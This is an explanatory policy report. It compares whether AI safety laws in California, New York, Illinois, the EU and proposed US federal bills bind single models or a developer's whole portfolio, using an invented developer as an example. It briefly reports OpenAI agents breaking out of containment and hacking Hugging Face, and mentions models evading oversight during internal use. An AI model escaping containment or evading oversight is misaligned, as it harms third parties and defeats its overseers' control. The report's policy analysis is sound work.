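# Should AI safety requirements bind each model or a developer's whole portfolio?

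## What it means to bind a model or a portfolio

Governments that regulate AI safety have to decide what their rules apply to. A rule can apply to each AI model separately, as when a drug regulator approves one drug at a time. It can also apply to the company that develops the models, or to the company's portfolio, meaning all the models it trains, holds, uses internally or offers to others. California, New York and Illinois have already had to choose when enacting laws on the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, compares those laws.

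An invented developer, Larkfield, makes the options easier to compare. Its flagship is the most capable model it sells. Its small, cheap model does simple jobs such as sorting email and has far more users than the flagship. Larkfield has never released its third model, which its own researchers use to write code and plan experiments for the next flagship.

| Larkfield's model | Who uses it | Operations used in training | Risk points |
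|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Paying customers | 2 × 10^26 | 4 |
| Small model | Paying customers, in large numbers | 10^25 | 1 |
| Research model | Larkfield's own staff | 8 × 10^25 | 10 |

The risk points, like the company, are invented, and nobody can score real models this neatly. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, judged risk even harder to measure than capability. But the points help show what different rules would do. A safety rule could apply to the flagship alone, to the two models on sale, to all three models, to the way Larkfield runs its offices and computers, or to the models' combined 15 points.

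### Models, versions and training compute

For current AI, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters together with their architecture. The parameters are numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. The architecture is the plan for combining them with an input to produce an output. Customers normally use a system, which consists of one or more models, an interface for getting text or images in and out, and the configuration that connects the parts. The difference can decide a court case. The paper describes a Chinese prosecution over the chatbot app AlienChat. The court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material, and placed the fault with the developer of the system and not with the underlying model.

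Models also change after their first training. Larkfield might give its flagship some extra training on legal documents, which engineers call fine-tuning, and sell the result as version 1.1. A version is a particular state of a model. Under a rule that applies to each model, whether version 1.1 needs new tests depends on whether it counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that legislators can draw this line well, because a strict definition would require new disclosures after every minor tweak, while a more general one could easily miss the changes that matter. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to draw it with numerical thresholds. As Bullock and colleagues report, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a covered model itself if the extra training took at least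 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A count of 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion operations. People disagree about what to count. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" for the first stage only, though they cite estimates from 2025 that the later stage took 10 to 20 percent of the total. They also ask whether the count should include failed runs that the developer had to restart, or the computing used to make artificial training data.

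A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to write into law, partly because nobody can measure it until training is over, so lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead, which a developer can estimate before training starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 1047 both used a figure of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" above 10^25. The drawback, as Bullock and colleagues put it, is that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk.

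There is evidence that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is why Larkfield's research model has the highest risk score in the table even though it falls below 10^26 operations.

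Larkfield's use of that model is an example of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. The example is realistic. 机器之心 describes three Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, that the company has not released. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on public release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation of AI systems. A rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model would not cover the internal use of unreleased models.

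### Trigger, duty and accounting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes designing regulation, to a first approximation, as working out which entities must comply with which obligations. Arguments about models and portfolios often blur these two questions and add a third, whether a company may offset one product's results against another's. It helps to separate the trigger (who must comply), the duty (what they must do) and the accounting (whether results can be offset).

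The trigger is the test for whether a law applies. It can concern a model, such as whether Larkfield has trained one with more than 10^26 operations, or it can concern the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced, general-purpose AI. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several company tests, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 AI employees, alongside the 10^26 figure. Lawmakers can also regulate others besides developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from a Washington think tank, notes that SB 1047 would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors.

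Any trigger will miss some developers. A start-up that owned only Larkfield's small model would escape most of these tests, and that may be fine for now. But in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the frontier AI law passed after the veto of SB 1047, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

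The duty is what a covered company must do, and which of its models or activities it must do it for. The trigger does not determine the duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a law that would apply to any developer with at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would then regulate that developer's risky activities in general, including how it vets staff and protects trade secrets. Such a law would cover Larkfield because of its flagship, and the rules would also apply to its research model, despite the smaller training run. A law could also do the reverse, identifying Larkfield by its spending and then requiring a separate test of each of its models.

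Many proposals combine company duties with model duties. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent safety testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. A single duty can also have its own threshold, which can matter as much as the main trigger. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

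Accounting concerns whether good performance in one product can offset bad performance in another. This question arises only when the duty involves a quantity. If Larkfield must report serious accidents, an accident-free year for the small model does not excuse it from reporting the research model's accidents. But if the law sets a limit of 6 risk points, it has to specify whether the small model's low score can offset a higher score for the research model, and the answer greatly affects what Larkfield does next.

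### Four forms of rule

A per-model rule requires each covered model to meet the standard by itself. If the limit is 6 points for every model, Larkfield's flagship and small model pass and its research model fails. Larkfield then has to make the research model safer, restrict it or stop using it, and improving the other two won't help. If the rule covers only models on sale, Larkfield complies, because the research model is not on sale.

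Testing each model separately can miss serious risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with two models. One is a very capable autonomous agent that has none of the dangerous, non-public data on creating biological threats. The other is much weaker but has some of that data. Together, the models could create serious risks that neither creates alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also question whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

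A developer-wide duty governs the company's conduct as a whole. Larkfield might have to publish a safety framework (a document on how it will detect and handle severe risks), guard all its models against theft, and monitor what its staff and its AI agents do with the research model. SB 53 relies heavily on duties like these. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Some of the relevant facts are about the company rather than any one model. For example, Anthropic's proposed measurements include the share of AI research done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

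A developer-wide duty is broader than a per-model rule but not necessarily stricter. Larkfield could breach such a duty even if all its models were harmless, for instance by guarding a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government stole it. If the duty covers only procedures, Larkfield could also comply and still leave the research model at 10 points.

A portfolio average limits the mean across a developer's models, so a safer model can offset a riskier one. Larkfield's three models total 15 points, an average of 5, so the company would meet a limit of 6 without changing its research model. Launching a trivial fourth model worth 1 point would lower the average to 4, even though the total would rise to 16. If the regulator instead weighted each model by its sales, the research model wouldn't count at all, because Larkfield doesn't sell it.

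A portfolio cap limits the total risk from all of a developer's models together. Under a cap of 12 points, Larkfield is 3 over, and the trivial fourth model raises its total further. A company can also exceed the cap when each of its models looks acceptable separately. For example, three models with 5 points each would satisfy both the per-model limit and the average limit, but their total of 15 would exceed the cap. The total should also include the extra risk from models working together, as in the biological example, so adding up the models' separate scores may understate it.

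The recent proposal closest to a cap is based on compute, which is much easier to count than risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to log all the computing it does, so that outsiders can verify a limit on the share used to make AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. But a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its capabilities research and still report the same percentage, so a true cap would have to limit the total as well.

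Regulating a developer is a separate idea from averaging across its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers, and the possible requirements they list range from disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. None of these lets a safe model offset a dangerous one. A law could cover Larkfield because of its size, impose company-wide security duties, and still hold every model to the same hard limit. The case for developer-wide duties therefore neither justifies averaging nor is weakened by objections to it.

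### Why compare AI with fuel economy

Portfolio averages have a long history in the car industry. The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme, which grew out of a law Congress passed in 1975, judges each carmaker on the average of its fleets. A company may sell a car that burns a lot of fuel if it also sells enough economical ones. Researchers have spent decades studying how carmakers used the credits they earn by beating the standard, and how they responded once targets came to depend on a vehicle's class and size. AI law has no comparable record, since SB 53 is little more than a year old. The carmakers' behaviour is therefore useful evidence about what AI developers might do under similar rules. Whether it carries over depends on how alike fuel and risk are. Gallons add up across cars, so a gallon that one driver saves makes up for a gallon that another burns. It is much harder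 to see how a harmless email sorter makes up for any of the danger from Larkfield's research model.

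## What current AI laws and proposals bind

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. Congress is considering three proposals, and six companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Most of the laws combine requirements for the company as a whole with requirements for each model. Under these laws, a developer that has trained at least one very large model must keep a company safety framework and report on each model it releases. None of the laws lets a developer offset a dangerous model with a safer one.

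### One template in three states

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the legislature then replaced its text with wording much closer to California's. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) dates that change to 27 March 2026. The section on company disclosure statements takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

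California's SB 53 bases a developer's duties on both the computation used to train its model and the company's revenue. The law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model learns from broad data and can adapt to many different tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue has fewer duties. It must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

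If Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, earns more than $500 million a year, it is a large frontier developer in all three states, because its flagship took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It would have become one as soon as it began training the flagship, well before it could sell the model. Moving the flagship's sales into a subsidiary wouldn't change this, since the revenue test includes affiliates.

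The state laws settle one dispute about training compute by counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Version 1.1 of Larkfield's flagship is therefore a frontier model too, however little extra training it received. According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models costing at least $5 million in compute. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and it can make a cheap model surprisingly capable. The legislature dropped the provision, so Larkfield's small model would fall outside all three laws even if Larkfield had distilled it from the flagship.

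The main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. All three laws require it to cover the same ten subjects. Larkfield would have to explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight during internal use. Larkfield would have to review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

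None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model. Larkfield chooses its own thresholds but must then follow them. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company could therefore make a voluntary per-model limit legally enforceable by including it in its framework, but it could also write a framework that commits it to very little.

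The model-level duty is to publish a transparency report by the time the developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must state the model's intended uses, its restrictions and some other basic facts. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The laws largely let the developer decide which modifications are substantial, and its framework must explain how. This avoids a definition that is too strict or too loose, but it gives Larkfield some control over how often it has to report.

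These reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and giving it to an outside tester does not count. For internal use, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to the change. The developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and what it assesses, and how thoroughly, again depends on its framework.

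New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. New York's fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day (Public.Law), which is trivial for a company of this size. The duty applies only to the company, and the statement doesn't cover the safety of its models.

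The largest difference is that, from 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

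CSIS discusses this audit together with mandatory outside evaluations of models, which legislators in California and New York had put into their bills and later removed. An evaluator tests what a model can do, whereas the Illinois auditor examines whether a company did what the law and its own framework required. Larkfield could get a clean audit if it faithfully followed a weak framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, similarly criticizes the state laws in general for requiring frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate.

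### Models that the company duties miss

In these states, a developer's company-wide framework has to cover only its *frontier models*, and the same limit applies to the quarterly summaries and incident reports. Larkfield's research model has the company's highest risk score, but it took 8 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the threshold. Because of its flagship, Larkfield would have to write a framework, register in two states and pay for an annual audit in Illinois, but none of that paperwork would have to mention the research model.

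The research model would probably still get some protection. A company that secures its flagship against theft may well keep its other models on the same computers, and the staff who monitor the flagship can monitor other models too. The California and Illinois laws also encourage developers to report serious incidents with foundation models that are not frontier models, though they do not require it. And if Larkfield had built the research model by training the flagship further, the flagship's compute would count toward the research model's total, and the research model would be covered. But a separately trained model that uses less than 10^26 operations is not covered, and recent Claude models show that a model can reach the frontier with less compute than that.

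A different trigger could close this gap. CSIS describes a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, that combines two compute spending tests: more than $5 million on the model, and more than $100 million on all the developer's models over the previous 12 months. Because the second test covers the developer's whole portfolio, the first threshold can be low. The bill would very likely cover Larkfield's research model. CSIS suggests that the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million but followed a much more expensive series of experiments. The bill was not close to passing when CSIS wrote about it.

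ARI also proposes a test of total spending, but uses it to narrow the law. A developer would be covered only if it had a model at or above 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The standards would apply to covered models whether customers or the company's own staff used them. Larkfield's research model might still fall outside the safety tests. It would be harder to leave out of the blueprint's separate quarterly disclosure on how far the company has automated its AI research and how well humans oversee that work. This disclosure concerns an activity, so a model that writes code for the next flagship is relevant whatever its training compute.

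California's process for updating its definitions is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still fit the technology, and send recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour simple numbers, which is partly why compute thresholds have lasted.

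### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act applies its requirements to individual models. CSIS describes two tiers, neither of which has a revenue test. Providers (the Act's word for companies that put a model on the market) of general-purpose models trained with more than roughly 10^23 operations have basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. At 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model for the upper tier directly.

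Because its threshold is lower, the EU's upper tier would include about six times as many models as the state laws. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimates for three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU tier would include all of them. These are outside estimates, and companies seldom publish their own figures, but the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the difference in coverage not to be large. The EU also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

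Larkfield's flagship and research models are both above 10^25 operations, and its small model is right at that threshold. But the Act's duties apply to models that a provider puts on the EU market, and Larkfield has never sold its research model. The research model might therefore fall outside the Act because it is not for sale, whereas California's law doesn't cover it because it is too small.

The Act describes its four upper-tier duties only in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details for the companies that sign it. The Code is structured like the state laws. Each signatory adopts one safety and security framework for the whole company. The framework sets out the company's method, including the levels of risk it will accept, and the company then submits a separate report applying that method to each upper-tier model. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend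 on the harm, ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for damage to property or health.

The Code also requires outside evaluators unless a company cannot find suitable experts or the new model has what CSIS calls a safe equivalent, a similar existing model already considered safe enough. If independent experts had thoroughly tested Larkfield's flagship and found its risks acceptable, Larkfield might release version 1.1, with its extra training on legal documents, without hiring them again.

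This exception is the only place in the current laws and codes where one model's good result can ease the requirements on another. The earlier result counts as evidence about the new model, not as an offset. If the two models are alike in the ways that matter, what testers learned about the first is probably true of the second. Larkfield could not use its harmless email sorter to excuse its research model, because the two have almost nothing in common. The risk is that a company might claim more similarity than there is, and small changes in training can sometimes have large effects on behaviour.

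In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Larkfield's flagship, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. When the original developer does further training, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model. Larkfield would therefore not have to restart the process for version 1.1, but it would still have to keep its risk assessment up to date.

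The EU's threshold scales with the original model, unlike SB 1047's fixed figure. This has the odd result that the larger the original model, the more a second company can change it without becoming responsible for it. Compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification matters, because a brief fine-tuning run can remove a model's safety training. The EU test is therefore a weak way to decide whether a modified model needs new tests, though it is reasonable for deciding who should do the paperwork.

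### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, but the federal government has already intervened against individual models. According to CSIS, the restricted release in April 2026 of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, led the White House to consider mandatory review before release. The executive order that followed in June made review voluntary. That same month, the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. By August, according to ARI, the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria", so in practice federal officials were applying a per-model rule that outsiders could not check.

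Congress has moved towards stronger rules this year. The Great American AI Act, a draft analysed in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's original version set duties according to developer size, including model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports. That version also aimed to replace state laws with uniform national standards.

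By December 2026 there were three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The main power in each proposal therefore applies to individual models, even if the proposal also places other requirements on the company.

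Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a per-model rule, because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because a developer would need approval only to release a model, this requirement by itself would not stop Larkfield from using its research model internally indefinitely.

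The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI developers and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators on site have a better chance of noticing a powerful unreleased model than officials who wait for an application. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

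The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Of the powers in the three proposals, this one comes closest to raising the accounting question, because someone would have to decide how to measure growth, and that choice would matter much more than the percentage in the rule. If regulators measured each developer's most capable model, Larkfield would gain nothing by adding weak ones. If they measured the average across its models, Larkfield could slow its measured growth by releasing a few trivial products. If they measured everything its models can do together, the rule would be closer to a cap.

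Unlike the MONITOR Act, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence focuses on the company. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord applies to companies that sign it, and the signing with President Trump took place on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

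Those standards will determine how useful the audits are. They could allow an auditor to check only that a company has a safety team that reports to somebody senior and keeps records, without examining any model. Or they could require the auditor to examine particular models, including unreleased ones. The list includes Nvidia, which is best known for making chips, and this suggests that the organisers were not thinking only of model size. A voluntary agreement can include any company willing to sign, without a threshold, but a company can also decline to sign, or stop complying, without breaking a law.

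### Whether any regime allows offsetting

No law in force, including those in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, lets a developer use a safe model to make up for a dangerous one or apply credit earned on one model to another. Nothing in the reporting by Hashim and colleagues suggests that the federal bills would change this, and a power to block a dangerous model would mean little if the developer could defend that model by pointing to its others. The Accord's known commitments, a safety team and an auditor, include nothing that could be averaged across models.

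The same is true of most of the legal duties, which require a company to do something specific, such as publish a framework. The only company-wide totals in these laws and proposals are financial. The state laws combine the revenue of affiliates, and the Michigan bill and ARI's blueprint combine spending on different models. These totals help decide who must comply, but they don't affect how much risk a company is allowed to create.

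Larkfield writes its own framework, so it might propose that its models be safe enough on average. The Illinois General Assembly text, whose wording matches that of the other two states, makes that difficult. The framework must include thresholds for identifying whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the company must describe how it applies mitigations based on those assessments. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a *single incident* involving a frontier model. A low average risk across the portfolio does not show whether one model could cause such an incident.

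The same definition explains why the state laws contain no portfolio cap. The laws address one incident at a time, so they define no total that a cap could limit. If Larkfield released ten frontier models, each with an acceptably small chance of causing a disaster, the state laws would require ten reports but no estimate of the chance that at least one of the ten would cause a disaster. The EU's Code also sets no numerical limit on the combined risk from a provider's models.

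| Regime, December 2026 | Trigger | Company duties | Model duties | Offsetting between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | A model above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports within 15 days | Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model at release | No |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted; disclosure section starts January 2027) | Same as California | As California, plus disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | Same as California | No |
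| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (enacted; framework and audits start in 2028) | Same as California | As New York, plus yearly independent audit | Same as California, with summaries in machine-readable form | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (Act in force; Code voluntary) | Model presumed to pose systemic risk at 10^25 operations, or designated by the AI Office | Under the Code, one safety and security framework | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reporting; under the Code, a report on each model | No; evidence from a similar safe model can replace outside evaluation |
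| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Advanced AI; the original version varied duties by developer size | Original version included frameworks and audits | Federal evaluation; government can block dangerous models | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Not the focus of the licensing rule | Evaluation and government approval before release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Advanced AI | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended actions by models | Evaluation; government can block dangerous models and require limits on capability growth | None reported; depends on how regulators measure growth |
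| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company signs | Internal safety team; outside auditor; minimum controls due January 2027 | None announced | None announced |

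## The arguments for regulating the developer and for testing each model

The state laws use the size of one model to decide which companies must comply, and then place most of their duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed such a hybrid in July 2025, shortly before California enacted SB 53, and thought it could be a sensible intermediate step. Their main proposal was to decide whom to regulate based on the company alone, not on its models. Other writers instead want a regulator to examine each powerful model, with the power to refuse it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly about whom to regulate and the advocates of testing argue mainly about what to require.

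### What SB 1047 showed about compute thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case on SB 1047. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Before putting the model to any real use, inside or outside the company, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have used or released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

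So the bill contained duties for each model and for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan class it as model-based because all of these duties depended on a model's training compute, which they consider an increasingly bad guide to what models can do. Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in the month of the veto. It gives better answers when it spends longer working on a user's question, so part of its ability comes from computing done after training. The smaller version, o1-mini, was also capable but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at coding and mathematics.

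A fixed threshold also ends up covering too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models pass 10^26 operations, and a regulator with few technical staff has to spend time on them. Bullock and colleagues describe a precedent from the 1990s, when US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Computers on general sale soon passed the limit, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the measure eventually became useless.

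This evidence is good, and the recent Claude models trained below 10^26 operations have made it stronger. But it doesn't show that a law should abandon requirements for individual models. SB 1047 had trouble covering small, capable models partly because of a political choice. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That clause might have covered o1-mini. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the clause with the $100 million floor. As Bullock and colleagues explain, the original clause extended the law to efficient models, whereas the floor could only remove models from it.

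OpenAI, a large developer, made o1-mini, so any law that covered OpenAI and all its models would have covered o1-mini. A trigger of 10^26 operations might not have covered OpenAI in 2024, since Bullock and colleagues put the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, but a test of the company's spending very probably would have. The example therefore supports a trigger based on the company, but it supports duties that apply to all of a company's models at least as much.

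### Risks that no model test can find

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger lies outside any one model. Their examples include stolen algorithms, risky combinations of models, an insider who sabotages a company's safety systems, and a company that quietly abolishes an internal check on its own conduct. If a developer uses a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what the developer intends) to train other models or monitor the company's security, the damage could also spread to models and systems that seemed safe when tested separately.

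Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the same point about auditors. They warn against "abstraction errors", which means examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole organisation. They say that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so it isn't fully independent support.

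This is the best part of their case. No test of Larkfield's flagship would reveal that a researcher has copied an unpublished training method. But the argument is about duties, and a law can impose duties on a company whatever its trigger. SB 1047 would have required senior staff to take responsibility for compliance and the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls. Its weakness was that these duties applied only to covered models and their derivatives. Larkfield would have had to protect its flagship, assuming the training cost more than $100 million, but not its research model. The legislature could have fixed this by widening the duties without changing the trigger.

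Nobody has measured how much of the total risk arises outside models. Most of the harm from a stolen algorithm comes after somebody trains a model with it, and a saboteur inside a company can do more damage if the company has a dangerous model. Company-wide duties cover risks that model tests miss, but the tests are still worth doing.

### When a model counts as new

A law that sets requirements for each new model has to define what counts as a new model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) reports that developers change their models' parameters almost every week. Some changes add features that the company announces, and others resemble bug fixes. Researchers are also working on models that keep learning while people use them, which would leave no obvious point where one model ends and another begins.

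SB 1047 shows how awkward the drafting can get. Besides covered models, it regulated "derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the extra training took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which were neither covered models nor derivatives. The drafters presumably wanted to spare small companies that adapt someone else's model. But version 1.1 of Larkfield's flagship, with its modest extra training on legal documents, might have been exempt as well.

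To get around the problem, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report at regular intervals on its tests and precautions, and on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

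This works well for disclosure. Somebody still has to judge which changes are major, but if Larkfield wrongly treats a change as minor, the next regular report should reveal it. It works less well for approval, because a permit has to apply to something specific. If Larkfield alters its flagship model a week after getting a permit, the regulator needs to know whether the permit still applies.

A regulator could keep a register of AI models like the list of chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency keeps under the Toxic Substances Control Act. As Bullock and colleagues explain, that list covers substances that companies make or have made in the country. Any other substance counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. The AI regulator could relax the rules for each model as it came to understand the risks. But a listed chemical stays the same, whereas a model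 that changes weekly would repeatedly count as new unless the law ignored small changes. The regulator would then have to define "small". It might do this with repeat tests, requiring a full review only when the results moved by more than an agreed amount.

### Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

A law could avoid proxies like compute and apply directly to any model with a dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. These properties would also tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if Larkfield's legal duties begin when it discovers a dangerous capability, it has a reason to stop looking for one. That could be very harmful, because the public learns much of what it knows about the risks from developers.

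They give no example of a company that has avoided testing for this reason, but the incentive is plausible. It depends on whether a company that hasn't tested its product escapes the rules or is barred from selling it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a study of whether drug-style licensing would suit AI, describes the opposite incentive. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until it has given the regulator its test results. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would otherwise have collected, so the company has a reason to run more tests.

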